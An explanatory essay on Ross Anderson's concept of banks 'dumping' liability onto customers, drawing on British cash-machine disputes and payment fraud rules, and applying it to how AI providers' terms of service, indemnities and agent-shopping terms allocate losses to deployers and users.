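# Ross Anderson's "liability dumping" and the terms on which AI is deployed

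## What did Ross Anderson mean by dumping liability on customers?

Ross Anderson (1956–2024) was a security engineer at the University of Cambridge who studied how computer systems fail, especially those banks use to move money. From 1992 he advised people in court cases over disputed cash withdrawals. He came to think that many security systems had more to do with determining who would pay for losses than with preventing them.

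A company that runs a computer system can often arrange for somebody else to bear the loss when the system goes wrong. It may do so through the small print, its choice of technology, or its control of the records that would show what happened. Anderson developed this idea mainly by studying British banks. It is also relevant to artificial intelligence, because the companies that build AI models, the businesses that deploy them and the people who use them all accept terms that settle who pays for a mistake. Applying the idea to AI is an analogy, and how well it holds depends on exactly what Anderson claimed about banks.

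Anderson's wording changed over the years. In *Liability and Computer Security* (1994), he wrote that many security systems are "at least as much about shedding liability as about minimising risk". By 2005 he was using the verb "dump". In *Chip and Spin*, Anderson, Bond and Murdoch accused the banking industry of trying to "dump the liability on cardholders or merchants" and warned it about the political consequences of "risk-dumping". His slides for *Closing the Phishing Hole*, a 2007 talk for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, described online businesses that "dump fraud risks that only they can practically control". He also used the noun "liability dumping", though seemingly rarely. In *Risk and Privacy Implications of Consumer Payment Innovation in the Connected Age* (2012), he listed it with fraud and "rip-offs" among the things from which payment regulators should protect consumers,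 without defining it.

All these phrases describe the same practice, in which the party that controls a system uses contract terms, technology or control of the evidence to make others bear the system's losses. It is reasonable for a customer to pay for her own carelessness with a card, but Anderson objected when she had to pay for a failure that only the bank could have prevented.

Anderson thought other businesses did this too. In the 1994 paper he pointed to software firms that charge a substantial fee to install an upgrade. Most clients save the money by installing it themselves, and so lose much of their ability to sue if the upgrade corrupts their files. Firms writing custom software get the client to sign off every tiny change to the specification, which has the same effect. Anderson wrote that a manager who cannot pass the blame to a supplier, a consultant or another department may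 try to pass it to customers, especially if the business is a monopoly or a cartel.

### How the loss moves

Suppose a customer finds a cash withdrawal on her statement that she did not make. The bank runs the cash machine, the network and the computers behind them, and it keeps the logs. It tells her that its system is secure and that nobody can withdraw money without her card and PIN. By that reasoning, she must be lying, have forgotten the withdrawal, or have negligently let a relative use her card and PIN. To rebut this, she would have to show whether the fault lay in the card, the machine, the network, the settlement system or the branch's procedures, and she can inspect none of them. Because she pays, the bank loses nothing and has little reason to find out what happened or to stop it happening to the next customer.

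The burden of proof is the duty to prove the disputed facts, and the side that carries it loses if nobody can prove them. Anderson thought that whichever side carried it in a cash-machine dispute would lose. A customer who must find the fault in a bank's computers will almost certainly fail. But a bank that must prove its computers are secure will also struggle once the customer brings an expert who knows where to look.

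Once customers bear the losses, the bank stops investigating. This is an example of moral hazard, in which people take less care when someone else pays for the loss. Anderson is therefore making two claims, and either could be true without the other. He says the arrangement is unfair because the wrong person pays, and he predicts that the system itself will get worse.

### The British cash machines

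British banks said for years that "phantom withdrawals", debits from a cash machine that the customer knew nothing about, could not occur. Yet they admitted to an error rate of one in 34,000. Anderson calculated that, with about a billion cash-machine transactions a year in Britain, this rate would produce roughly 30,000 phantom withdrawals and other malfunctions a year, not counting any caused by crime.

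*Banking and Bookkeeping*, a chapter of Anderson's 2020 textbook, traces most of the phantom withdrawals of the early 1990s to processing errors, cards and PINs stolen from the post, and dishonest or negligent bank staff. A fraudster named Andrew Stone changed the account number on his own bank card to his wife's and found that he could draw money from her account with his own PIN. The bank had written the encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip without tying it to the account number, so the same trick worked on every account at that bank, however carefully customers guarded their cards and PINs.

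John Munden, a police constable in a village near Cambridge, came back from holiday in September 1992 to find his account at the Halifax Building Society empty. His statement showed six withdrawals, £460 in all, that he did not recall making. He complained, and the Halifax had him prosecuted for attempting to obtain money by deception.

Evidence at the trial in February 1994 showed that the Halifax had no security management or quality assurance, and that its programmers changed the live software as often as twice a week. The manager who gave the technical evidence had written the system twenty years earlier. He said that bugs could not cause disputed transactions because the program was written in assembler, a low-level programming language, so any bug would make it crash. Between 150 and 200 other transactions were in dispute, and nobody had investigated those either. The magistrates still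 convicted Munden, and the police suspended him.

Before the appeal, the prosecution produced a report from the Halifax's auditors saying that the system was secure, and the defence asked for its own expert to have the same access to it. The Halifax refused, so the court threw out all of its computer evidence. Munden was acquitted and got his job back.

Two earlier prosecutions, of Norma Hendy and of Philip De Mott, a taxi driver accused of stealing £50 from a colleague, had gone much the same way. In each, the bank swore that its systems were sound but refused the defence's demand for its security manuals and audit reports, and the case collapsed. Anderson concluded that engineers must design any system meant to supply evidence to survive detailed examination by a hostile expert. He conceded that the defence's tactic worked whether or not the accused was guilty, which worried Scotland Yard.

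People who sued for their money did worse. Around two thousand customers jointly sued thirteen banks and building societies for about £2 million. The banks persuaded the court that the cases differed too much to be heard together, so it split the claim into small cases that the victims lacked the expertise to pursue. Stone later went to prison for his part in the thefts. The McConvilles, whose name was on the claim, still never got their money back, according to Anderson, an expert in the case.

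A photograph of the person at the cash machine would have settled many of these disputes cheaply. During the wave of fraud in 1992–94, a few British banks had cameras on their machines, and *Banking and Bookkeeping* records that the other banks pressed them to take the cameras out. This is Anderson's account, and he was on the customers' side. If it is right, the other banks were trying to get rid of a source of evidence, not just failing to look for it, because it threatened the banks' common position that the machines could not be wrong.

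### The American rule

Dorothy Judd told Citibank that she had not made cash-machine withdrawals worth $800. Citibank replied, as a British bank would have, that its systems were secure, so she must have made them. In 1980 a New York judge found for her, refusing to rule that a credible witness faced with the adverse "testimony" of a machine also faced "an unmeetable burden of proof".

Regulation E, the US Federal Reserve's rule on electronic payments, takes the same approach. In Anderson's summary, a bank must refund a disputed transaction unless it can prove that the customer is committing fraud. General assurances that the system is secure do not count as proof. Anderson's summary slightly overstates the protection, since a customer who reports a loss too late can still forfeit the refund.

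British bankers said that such a rule would ruin them, because customers would rush to make false claims. The objection is serious, since anyone can withdraw money and then deny it, and a bank that always pays encourages people to try. Anderson replied that, according to the American trade literature of 1991, false claims cost a US bank only about $15,000 a year on average, too little to justify any serious security programme. In New York and Los Angeles, where the risk was higher, banks put up cameras.

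The figure rebuts the prediction of ruin, since American banks had operated under the rule for a decade, but it does not show that the cost would have been as low in Britain. The United States had thousands of banks, many of them small, so an average per bank is a poor guide to what a large British bank would have paid. Daily withdrawal limits also kept each false claim small, and online transfers have no such built-in limit.

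Anderson also found that British banks spent more on security than American ones, even though it was the American banks that had to pay for fraud. This was awkward for his argument that paying for fraud makes a bank careful. British banks and building societies bought hardware security modules, tamper-resistant machines that process PINs so that no employee ever sees one, while most American banks only encrypted the PINs in software.

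Anderson thought the modules were there for "due diligence rather than security". A module could benefit an American bank only by preventing fraud, and American banks generally judged that not worth the price. A British bank could also use the module to argue in court that its staff could not know the PIN, so the customer must have given it away. This fits how the banks argued in the cases where Anderson gave advice. However, he inferred this purpose from the pattern of spending and did not rule out more ordinary causes, such as differences in the size and age of the two countries' banks.

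If he was right, money spent on security is a poor measure of how safe a system is, because some of it buys evidence. Anderson and Moore later stated the finding more strongly in *Information Security Economics*, writing that British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud. They suggested that this "may have been" moral hazard, with staff growing lazy and careless because they knew that complaints would go nowhere. They gave no figures for the claim there, and later loss data are a better test of it than this comparison.

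### Why a forged signature was void and a stolen PIN was not

The cash-machine cases concerned one technology. The history of the signature, which Bohm, Brown and Gladman (2000) set out in detail in *Electronic Commerce*, allowed the idea to be applied more widely. Bohm was a solicitor, and Brown and Gladman were specialists in computing and security.

Under section 24 of the Bills of Exchange Act 1882, a forged signature on a cheque is "wholly inoperative". If a bank pays out on a cheque that its customer did not sign, it must refund the money, even if the forgery was convincing and the clerk was careful. A bank in England cannot escape this through its terms and conditions. The Act codified an older principle that whoever relies on a signature must prove it genuine. There is a narrow exception for customers whose conduct misled the bank, for instance by keeping quiet about a relative's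 earlier forgeries. The bank can choose its precautions, such as paying small cheques without checking them and telephoning the customer about large ones, but it bears any loss from forgery.

A PIN or a password is not a signature, so the Act does not cover it. When banks moved their customers to cash machines, telephones and websites, they could write new rules on who pays for an impostor's transactions. They also had a strong financial motive for the move. According to a 1996 survey, a transaction cost $1.07 in a branch and one cent over the internet.

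The evidence changed along with the law. A forger has to imitate a signature, and the imitation can be examined. In controlled trials that Bohm and colleagues cite, professional document examiners misattributed 6.5% of documents, against 38.3% for untrained people. But a stolen PIN is an exact copy, so the bank's computer receives the same four digits whether the customer typed them, a thief learned them by watching her, or a dishonest employee took them from the bank's own system. There is no obvious way to find out which happened.

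Card payments in shops lay in between. In *Chip and Spin*, Anderson and colleagues treated a forged signature on a card voucher as void, like one on a cheque. Bohm and colleagues thought instead that section 24 did not normally apply to cards, and that customers were protected by the Consumer Credit Act 1974, which capped their loss on a credit card at £50, and by bank terms modelled on it. In practice the difference hardly mattered, because the banks generally paid.

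### Passwords, phishing and Chip and PIN

Some of the new online terms were harsh. Egg, the internet bank of the insurer Prudential, made customers responsible for any instruction it received before they reported a problem, "even if it was not given by you". The £50 limit no longer applied, so customers could lose their whole balance, up to any withdrawal limit. Egg's terms also made its own records of instructions sent over the internet "conclusive unless there is a clear mistake". Customers would notice a missing card, but they had no such warning when a password leaked.

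Not every bank wrote terms like these in 2000. Bohm and colleagues found that the Halifax and the Bank of Scotland had terms similar to Egg's, but the Co-operative Bank and Lloyds TSB kept the £50 limit, and one service of HFC Bank charged the customer nothing for fraud over the internet. These differences at least show that the technology did not require the harsher terms. Looking back in 2012, Anderson wrote that after some vacillation the banks had harmonised their terms, so that a customer who accepted a password was liable for any transaction the bank said the password had authorised.

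Phishing, in which criminals lure people to a copy of their bank's website and collect their passwords, made these terms harder to justify. The 2007 talk mainly proposed making payments reversible so that banks could claw back stolen money, but it also bears on the question of control. Anderson reported that a typical bank recovered between 60% and 95% of the money taken by phishing, and that the bank that recovered only 60% suffered most of the losses, because thieves went where they could keep the proceeds. Customers had no say in how much their bank recovered or which banks thieves targeted. Banks also sent them messages with links to click, which trained them in the habit that phishing exploits.

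Between 2003 and 2006, Chip and PIN replaced the signature in British shops with a chip card and a PIN. While it was being introduced, the legal news service Out-Law quoted Anderson's warning that banks were using the change to "dump liability for fraud on to merchants and customers". Banks rewrote their contracts with shops so that a shop without the new terminals paid for disputed transactions. Once a shop had the terminals, the loss formally fell on the bank, but banks in much of Europe told the cardholder she was liable because her card and PIN had been used.

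The bank's record that a customer's PIN had been verified could be false. In 2009 Anderson, Steven Murdoch and Saar Drimer investigated complaints from people whose stolen cards had been used in shops, supposedly with the correct PIN. They built a device that sits between the card and the terminal. It signals to the terminal that the card has accepted the PIN, and to the card that the customer is signing instead. A thief can then enter any four digits, and the receipt will show that the PIN was verified. A French gang used this method to steal about €600,000 in some 7,000 transactions. According to *Banking and Bookkeeping*, it kept working in Britain until 2017. Until researchers showed how the method worked, victims who told the truth had no way to rebut the bank's log.

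### Rules that customers cannot keep

By then few banks claimed outright that every use of a password bound the customer. Their contracts and codes said that customers would get their money back if they had been careful. The British Banking Code, a voluntary standard, had once made customers liable for "gross negligence", but from 2000 it made them liable for acting "without reasonable care", which is easier to allege. The 2008 edition added that breaking the account's terms and conditions might count as a lack of care, as the computer-security blog Light Blue Touchpaper (2008) pointed out. A customer's refund could therefore depend on what those terms required.

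For *International Comparison of Bank Fraud Reimbursement* (2016), Becker, Hutchings, Anderson and colleagues read the terms of 30 banks in 25 countries. Twenty-six of the banks had rules about writing down a PIN. Six forbade it, and five said only to keep the note somewhere "safe". HSBC in Britain told customers to keep their security details unique to their HSBC accounts, although the British banks' trade association had earlier recommended that customers change all their PINs to match one card's. OCBC in Singapore told online customers not to use a computer "which cannot be trusted", but didn't explain how to tell whether a computer could be trusted.

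Becker and colleagues then showed extracts from such terms to 151 people in Germany, Britain and the United States. Only 35% said they had understood everything. The share was 45% among Americans, 39% among the British and 22% among Germans. Participants rated their own understanding, so these figures measure confidence better than comprehension. They were also better educated than average, so the share of bank customers who understand everything is probably lower.

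Customers can understand a bank's security rules and still be unable to follow them. *Are Payment Card Contracts Unfair?* (Bentham's Gaze, 2016) reports a companion survey of 241 British bank customers, in which 19% had four or more PINs and a quarter had forgotten a PIN at least once. People used 48% of all PINs no more than once a month. The researchers concluded that typical customers cannot remember all their PINs unaided, so they write them down or reuse them. Bohm and colleagues had noted in 2000 that telephone banks asked for, say, the third, sixth and seventh characters of a password, which hardly anyone can supply without seeing it written out. Yet the Woolwich forbade customers of its online service to keep a written record of their security details, and those who broke its terms lost the £50 limit.

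Becker and colleagues gave their participants a case that shows how a bank can use such a rule. A thief stole a woman's purse on the London Underground and withdrew cash before she could cancel the card. The Financial Ombudsman, who settles disputes between British banks and their customers, inferred from the successful withdrawal that she had most likely kept her PIN with the card, though nobody had found a note of it. The Ombudsman treated this breach of the rule as gross negligence, so she got nothing. Before reading any terms, 81.5% of the British participants thought the bank should repay her; afterwards 66.7% did. Among Americans, who read Citibank's terms, the share rose from 76.8% to 96.4%.

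If nearly everyone breaks some rule, a bank can find a breach in almost any disputed case, whether or not the breach had anything to do with the theft. The customer then has to prove that she was careful, which is no easier than proving that the bank's computers were at fault. Not every conduct rule is a pretext, though. Bohm and colleagues did not object to the £50 charge for a lost card, because people can look after a card and report its loss. Britain has since required banks to reimburse most victims who are tricked into sending a payment themselves.

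American banks have less to gain from such rules, because Regulation E does not let them refuse a refund even when the customer was grossly negligent. Becker and colleagues noted that these banks can still argue that the customer entered the password and therefore authorised the payment.

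## What do AI contracts make deployers and users responsible for?

A bank deals with its customer directly, under one set of terms, but there is often another business between the developer of an AI model and the person who reads its answers. For instance, a shop that wants a chatbot can pay OpenAI for access to a model through an API, an interface that lets the shop's software call OpenAI's. The shop is then the deployer. It accepts OpenAI's business terms, and its customers accept the shop's terms. When someone uses ChatGPT, OpenAI is both developer and deployer, and there is only one contract.

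Developers' business terms make deployers responsible for their own customers. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, an API customer promises to ensure that its users follow OpenAI's documentation. Meta's equivalent, as recorded by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, is broader: "You are responsible for your End Users' compliance with the Terms". OpenAI also lets people build "GPTs", customised versions of ChatGPT that others can use. As between the builder and OpenAI, the builder is "solely responsible" for what she puts into her GPT and for any output based on it, though OpenAI's model writes that output.

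### What users accept

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) have applied to individuals outside Europe since 1 January. They include a warranty disclaimer, which means the supplier does not promise that the product is accurate or fit for a purpose. OpenAI supplies ChatGPT "as is", and the user agrees that any use of its output is at her "sole risk". She is also responsible for "Content", which OpenAI defines as both what she types and what the model replies.

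The terms also require the user to check ChatGPT's output for accuracy before using or sharing it. She must not use output about a person to make important decisions about them, such as whether to give them credit, a job or medical treatment. The second rule is reasonable, because an employer can easily avoid rejecting an applicant on the basis of ChatGPT's output. The duty to check is harder to meet, because people often ask a model questions when they don't know the answer and couldn't tell a good answer from a bad one. Ordinary users will often break this rule, as they do banks' rules on PINs.

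Even products made for professionals come with a similar rule. OpenAI sells ChatGPT for Healthcare, but tells users to always verify the information and not to rely "primarily or solely" on the output when making decisions about a patient. The same document describes OpenAI's services as "not intended for use in the diagnosis or treatment of any health condition". A hospital can still use the product for letters and summaries, but if a doctor lets it influence a diagnosis, OpenAI can cite both clauses.

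A liability cap limits what a user can recover for a loss. OpenAI excludes liability for indirect losses, such as lost profits, and caps everything else at $100 or the fees the user paid in the previous twelve months, whichever is greater. Someone who has paid $20 a month for the past year could recover at most $240. These limits apply only as far as the law allows.

She must also take most disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, unless she opts out within 30 days of opening her account. She can still use small claims court, but she gives up the right to join a class action. An expert who could show why a model made a particular mistake would cost far more than $240, so few people have reason to bring a claim alone. The customers who sued the British banks in the 1990s had the same problem after the court split up their joint claim. OpenAI's terms make claims a little easier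 to bring. When 25 or more people with the same or similar lawyers bring similar claims within 90 days, the arbitration company hears them in batches of up to 50, with one set of fees per batch. OpenAI also agrees not to seek its legal costs from a user unless her claim is frivolous.

Europeans get better terms. In OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, which cover the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain, the company promises "reasonable skill and care". It accepts responsibility for losses it causes by breaking the contract, and for losses that were reasonably foreseeable when the user signed up. Private users have no fixed cap on what they can claim and can sue in their local courts. They must still check the output and take responsibility for it.

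An addendum removes much of this for anyone who uses the service for business. It restores the liability cap of $100 or a year's fees and sends disputes to the courts of San Francisco. A freelance translator in Lyon therefore has fewer rights when she uses ChatGPT to draft an invoice than when she uses it to plan a holiday. Consumer law, which a later section covers, probably explains most of the difference. But OpenAI offers ChatGPT under both sets of terms, so the technology doesn't require the harsher set. The same was true of the banks' online terms in 2000.

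### Six services compared

It is common for AI providers to make users responsible for output, as OpenAI does. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort et al., 2026) examines the terms of six services from the viewpoint of a consumer in the EU: Anthropic's Claude, DeepSeek, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Mistral's Le Chat and ChatGPT. It uses copies archived on 6 November 2025, when Anthropic's consumer terms were a month old and Google's general terms dated from May 2024. The links on Microsoft's Copilot site led to a marketing page and a general document from February 2022, and the researchers found the Copilot terms only by searching the web.

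Their codebook listed 59 questions to answer about every set of terms, including whether the company gave any measure of quality and who was liable if an output broke the rules. Four people went through 21 documents, with a different pair for each of the six services. In 57 cases only one member of a pair had recorded an answer, and in 29 the two had recorded different answers. One of the four, who had experience with legal terms, settled these cases with each pair.

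None of the six companies promised any level of accuracy or performance. All made the user solely responsible for ensuring that outputs met the company's requirements, and liable, particularly to third parties, if they did not. According to Pandit and colleagues, an earlier comparison of 13 providers by Lilian Edwards and colleagues (2025) found much the same for copyright infringement, privacy breaches and illegal content.

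The objection to this arrangement is that the user has little control over the output. The company chose the training data, built the model, and adds hidden instructions, called a system prompt, to whatever the user types. If the output is unlawful, all she can do is reword her request and try again. Every company except Google expressly banned reverse engineering, so she may not take the system apart to find the cause. Mistral's terms also forbade the "customer" to report a "serious incident" to an authority unless AI law required it. Unreported incidents are harder to prove later, so this clause affects the evidence as well as who pays.

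The study's codebook covered liability for outputs that break rules on matters such as copyright or safety, but not for money a user loses by believing a wrong answer. Pandit and colleagues recorded no provider as liable for outputs, yet under its current European terms OpenAI accepts responsibility for some of a consumer's losses. The study is therefore better evidence about claims by third parties than about users' own losses. Users also have more control in some cases than in others. For example, a person can ask for a picture of a famous cartoon character and deliberately print it on T-shirts without OpenAI knowing.

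### Copyright promises and negotiated contracts

An indemnity is a promise by one party to cover the other's losses from third-party claims. It can protect either side. OpenAI requires businesses, but not private individuals, that use its consumer services to indemnify it against third-party claims arising from their use, including lawyers' fees.

OpenAI, in turn, indemnifies some customers against copyright claims. If a photographer sues an advertising agency over an image the agency made through the API, OpenAI promises to cover the claim. The promise covers API customers and "Enterprise" customers, a term that includes customers of the education and healthcare versions of ChatGPT but not of ChatGPT Business. This is an exception to the pattern, because it places the loss on the company that chose the training data.

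OpenAI's protection against infringement claims has six exclusions. Three depend largely on the customer's conduct. Customers lose the protection if they knew or should have known that the output was likely to infringe, if they switched off or ignored the filters and citation features, or if they had no right to use the material they entered. Two others exclude trademark claims over the use of output in trade, and output from another company's service.

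The remaining exclusion is for output that someone has modified or used with products that OpenAI did not provide. Read literally, it could remove most of the indemnity's protection, because a business that edits a paragraph has modified it, and API output normally reaches people through the deployer's own software. A court might read the clause as covering only changes that caused the infringement, but its wording has no such limit. OpenAI also gives no indemnity for beta services or for Prompt-to-Voice, a tool that creates synthetic voices from written descriptions.

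Exclusions of this kind are common in software contracts. In *API Indemnity Exclusion Unauthorized Input*, the tracking service ConductAtlas counts similar clauses on 225 of 343 platforms. More importantly, the promise covers only intellectual property, so it does not help a deployer whose chatbot gives a customer dangerous advice.

Some suppliers accept more than this. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, agreed in one customer contract to cover third-party claims arising from security incidents, except to the extent that the customer caused them. It also agreed to cover claims that its service infringed intellectual property or privacy rights. The contract shows a supplier accepting liability for failures in a system it runs, but because it is for computing, it does not show that any developer has agreed to pay for a model's wrong answers. OpenAI accepts much less liability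 to shops that supply product data to ChatGPT. Its *Merchant feed terms of service* cap its total liability at $1,000 and require the merchant to indemnify it against claims over the merchant's content.

### A €50,000 mistake

An invented example shows how a cap and an indemnity work together. A small firm that rents out cold-storage units pays a developer €200 a month for a chatbot on its website. The chatbot tells a fish dealer that a certain unit will keep his stock frozen, but the unit only chills, and €50,000 of fish spoils. The firm's contract caps the developer's liability at a year's fees, or €2,400.

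Suppose that the mistake lay entirely in the model, that the dealer can recover his full loss from whichever company he sues, and that the courts enforce every clause. Suppose also that the developer would spend €10,000 on lawyers if the dealer sued it, and that the firm and the developer can claim from each other only under their contract.

| Whom the dealer sues | Does the firm indemnify the developer? | Firm bears | Developer bears |
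|---|---|---|---|
| The firm | No | €47,600 | €2,400 |
| The developer | No | €0 | €60,000 |
| The developer | Yes | €60,000 | €0 |

If the dealer sues the firm, the cap leaves the firm with about 95% of the loss. The firm might not recover even the €2,400, because the developer may argue that the compensation paid to the dealer is an indirect loss, which such contracts usually exclude.

The cap does not protect the developer if the dealer sues it directly, because he never agreed to the cap. The indemnity covers that case by making the firm repay everything the developer had to pay him, plus the developer's legal costs, so the firm ends up worse off than if the dealer had sued the firm itself.

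The firm might try to pass the loss on again, with terms under which visitors rely on the chatbot at their own risk. If those terms were enforceable, the dealer would have no claim against the firm. The indemnity also protects the developer only as far as the firm can pay, so if the firm went bankrupt, the developer would have to bear the dealer's claim itself.

### When an agent buys the wrong thing

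Mistaken purchases raise the same problem for individuals. OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse are personal agents, AI systems that carry out tasks for a user, including shopping. A shopping agent can misread an instruction, invent a product feature or order ten of an item instead of one.

OpenAI added its clauses on Dots in September 2026, according to ConductAtlas. Under them, the user is responsible for the agent's actions and for "transactions made on your behalf". OpenAI also expects the user to supervise the agent in a way "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", monitor their accounts, and promptly report any errors to their bank or payment provider.

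Holding the user responsible for some of this is arguably fair, because she decides which accounts to connect and how much the agent may spend, and OpenAI cannot know whether she really wanted the expensive kettle. But careful instructions will not stop a model from making something up, and checking every purchase herself would defeat much of the purpose of having an agent.

Muse pays through Link, a digital wallet run by the payments company Stripe. If a shop does not accept Link, Stripe gives Muse a single-use virtual card "scoped to the approved purchase". The user approves each purchase with a fingerprint, a face scan or a passkey. However, Link tells users that this approval covers only the amount, and that they must pay even if the agent accidentally buys a different product.

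Under Stripe's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2026), in force since 20 October, a user who connects an agent authorises its transactions, including ones she did not intend and ones caused by "bugs, hallucinations and/or misinterpretations". The only exception is a technical failure or error by Stripe. Stripe also says that purchases by a connected agent do not count as "Unauthorized Transactions" under the protection it gives American consumers.

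These terms resemble Egg's, which held a customer to instructions she had never given. But Egg ran the system that accepted the instructions, whereas Stripe does not control how Muse reasons. Stripe accepts responsibility for its own errors and leaves responsibility for the agent's errors to others. Its terms are also milder in some respects. Its general liability cap is $200 or the price of the order, whichever is greater, and it considers refunds case by case. Users can check what the agent did in an action log, whereas bank customers disputing a cash withdrawal had no such log to check. Link also offers US residents free insurance on eligible purchases.

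A user whose agent chose the wrong item may struggle to get compensation. Link advises her to contact the agent's platform, because the platform made the shopping decision. OpenAI tells users of Dots to contact their payment provider. If an agent on terms like OpenAI's paid through Link, each company would refer her to the other. Similarly, *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions* reported that the new terms for Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that Meta acquired, make people solely responsible for what their agents do or fail to do.

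American contract law gives the user some protection. Forty-nine states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law under which a computer program can bind the person it acts for, even if nobody reviews the transaction. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* notes that a user can still cancel a mistaken purchase if she had no opportunity to prevent or correct the error, and that a company cannot remove this right through its terms. Companies use confirmation prompts partly because of this rule. It is doubtful whether Link's prompt is enough when the agent buys the wrong product, because the user has approved only a sum of money.

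Regulation E protects American customers against transfers made without their authority, but a user who connects an agent to her wallet has given it some authority. Banks could argue, as they do about passwords, that by connecting the agent she authorised the payment. It is unsettled whether permission to buy one thing extends to another. ConductAtlas judged that responsibility for unwanted purchases by agents was not clearly divided among AI companies, card networks and card issuers. The user's right to cancel is against the merchant, so it does not settle the question either. If she succeeds, the merchant bears the loss, although it had even less control over the agent than she did.

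## Does moving losses onto customers make systems less safe, and would it do so in AI?

Anderson predicted that systems would get worse when customers bore the losses, but his comparison of British and American cash machines was too rough to show whether he was right. Better evidence has appeared since, mostly about online fraud.

The prediction is related to a principle from the economics of accident law, which holds that a loss should fall on the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply, even if another party is more to blame. Bruce Schneier applied similar reasoning in *Eliminating Externalities in Financial Security*, a 2009 post on his blog, Schneier on Security. A thief had used an Illinois couple's password to take $26,500 from a credit line secured on their home, and the bank told them to repay it. Schneier argued that the bank should bear such losses whatever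 customers do, because they can neither inspect the bank's security nor improve it.

### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose a model's errors cost its users €1,000,000 a year. The developer could halve the errors by spending €200,000 a year on a fix. Users could also halve them by checking every answer, but their time would cost €900,000 a year.

| Precaution | Losses from errors | Cost of precaution | Total cost |
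|---|---|---|---|
| None | €1,000,000 | €0 | €1,000,000 |
| Developer makes the fix | €500,000 | €200,000 | €700,000 |
| Users check | €500,000 | €900,000 | €1,400,000 |

The developer is the least-cost avoider, and the fix would leave everyone together €300,000 a year better off. But if the developer's terms leave it with only 5% of the losses, it would spend €200,000 to save itself €25,000, its share of the €500,000 in losses that the fix prevents. The developer breaks even when it bears 40% of the losses (€200,000 ÷ €500,000). Below that share, it does better by leaving the errors in.

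The users bear the other 95%. Checking would save them €475,000 but cost them €900,000, so they are right not to check. Terms that require them to check don't change these amounts and only give the developer a clause to cite when a user complains.

A well-known reply from economists, which goes back to Ronald Coase, is that the terms decide who pays for the fix but not whether it happens. If the fix is worth more than it costs, the users can pay for it, whoever is liable. Here it would cost the developer €175,000 after its own saving and is worth €475,000 to the users, so any payment between those sums leaves both sides better off. If there are 100,000 users, the developer could cover the fix by charging each of them €3 more for a safer model.

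A reader of Schneier's post argued similarly that banks would improve their security to attract customers even if customers bore the losses. Another replied that no bank could be sure customers would choose better protection over a higher interest rate.

The economists' reply works only if bargaining is easy and users know what they are buying. A hundred thousand strangers will not organise over €3, and each would benefit from the fix even if only the others paid for it. They also cannot tell whether the developer has made the fix, so a developer could skip it and charge the extra €3 anyway. The reply is much stronger for a large deployer, such as a hospital chain, than for someone with a $20 subscription, because the deployer can test a model on its own questions before buying and has enough money at stake to negotiate.

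### Fraud losses in the United States

In *How Shifting Liability Explains Rising Cybercrime Costs*, Moore tested Anderson's prediction on complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. He sorted the crimes by who usually bears the loss. Banks and other intermediaries generally bear it for stolen cards, identity theft, phishing and goods that never arrive. Victims generally bear it when someone tricks them into sending money themselves, for example through a fake investment or a forged invoice. In 2023 people reported losing $628 million to crimes where intermediaries usually bear the loss and $11.5 billion to crimes where victims usually do.

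The categories Moore lists in the second group add up to only $9.7 billion, so the larger total appears to include others, such as data breaches, that his table leaves out. The gap is still very large. Moore attributes it to banks' incentive to fight the frauds they have to pay for, which leads criminals to move to those the banks can ignore.

He had been a victim himself. In April 2024 he paid a fraudulent request for $789.99 through PayPal. He reported it the next evening, and PayPal closed the case 18 minutes later because he had made the payment himself. The money left his bank more than a day after that, so a prompt warning to call the bank would probably have saved it. Neither company refunded him.

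The comparison has two serious weaknesses, though. First, the crimes are different. A bank can block a stolen card number automatically, but it is harder to stop a customer who is determined to send her savings to a man she believes she will marry. Investment fraud would probably cause larger losses than card fraud under any liability rule. Second, the figures depend on who complains to the FBI. Someone whose bank has refunded a card payment has little reason to complain, and may not count the money as lost if she does.

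Newer figures fit Moore's argument less well, and they show that who pays cannot be the only thing driving cybercrime losses. In the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), losses in the categories he listed come to about $1.19 billion where intermediaries usually pay and $15.9 billion where victims usually do. The losses that victims usually bear are still 13 times as large, but they have grown by 64% since 2023, while those that intermediaries usually bear have grown by 89%. Moore gave phishing as an example of a problem that banks had under control, but reported phishing losses rose from $18.7 million to $215.8 million over the same period, even though complaints fell.

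### Britain makes the banks repay

A better test is to change who pays for the same crime, as Britain has done. Since October 2024, its banks and other payment firms have had to reimburse most people who are tricked into sending money to a fraudster. The victim's bank and the receiving bank each pay half. They must repay up to £85,000 per claim, usually within five working days, and may deduct up to £100. A bank can refuse if the customer ignored warnings or was otherwise not cautious enough, but not if the customer was vulnerable in a way that affected their ability to protect themselves. The rule excludes payments abroad and payments to cryptocurrency exchanges.

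Before this, many large banks followed a voluntary code, and in 2023 they repaid 68% of their customers' losses. Firms outside the code repaid 17%. Receiving banks generally paid nothing, although the fraudsters used accounts at these banks.

The Payment Systems Regulator, which introduced the main rule, commissioned a study of the rule's first year. Frontier Economics, in its *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), estimated that losses to these scams were 21% lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The share of losses that victims got back rose from 54% to 65%, including losses to scams the rule doesn't cover. For claims the rule does cover, the Payment Systems Regulator (2026) puts the share at 88% up to March 2026.

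The fall was largest among the firms whose incentives the rule had changed most. The five firms whose accounts had received the most fraud, relative to their payments, cut it by between 52% and 94%. The five that had received the least cut it by at most 23%, and some did not cut it at all. Firms with unusually bad figures often improve anyway, so this pattern does not prove that the rule caused the fall. But firms also told the evaluators why they had acted. The chief executive of one firm that had never joined the voluntary code led a review of its fraud controls, and the firm called the new rule "the main driver behind the investment".

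UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade association, reports instead that losses from these scams rose by 19% in 2025. It includes business and international payments, and it counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counted it when the victim paid. Victims of investment fraud can take 18 months to report it, so many of the claims closed in 2025 concerned payments made before the rule. Because of the same delay, Frontier Economics had to leave out scams that took more than six months to come to light, and it cannot yet say whether those have fallen.

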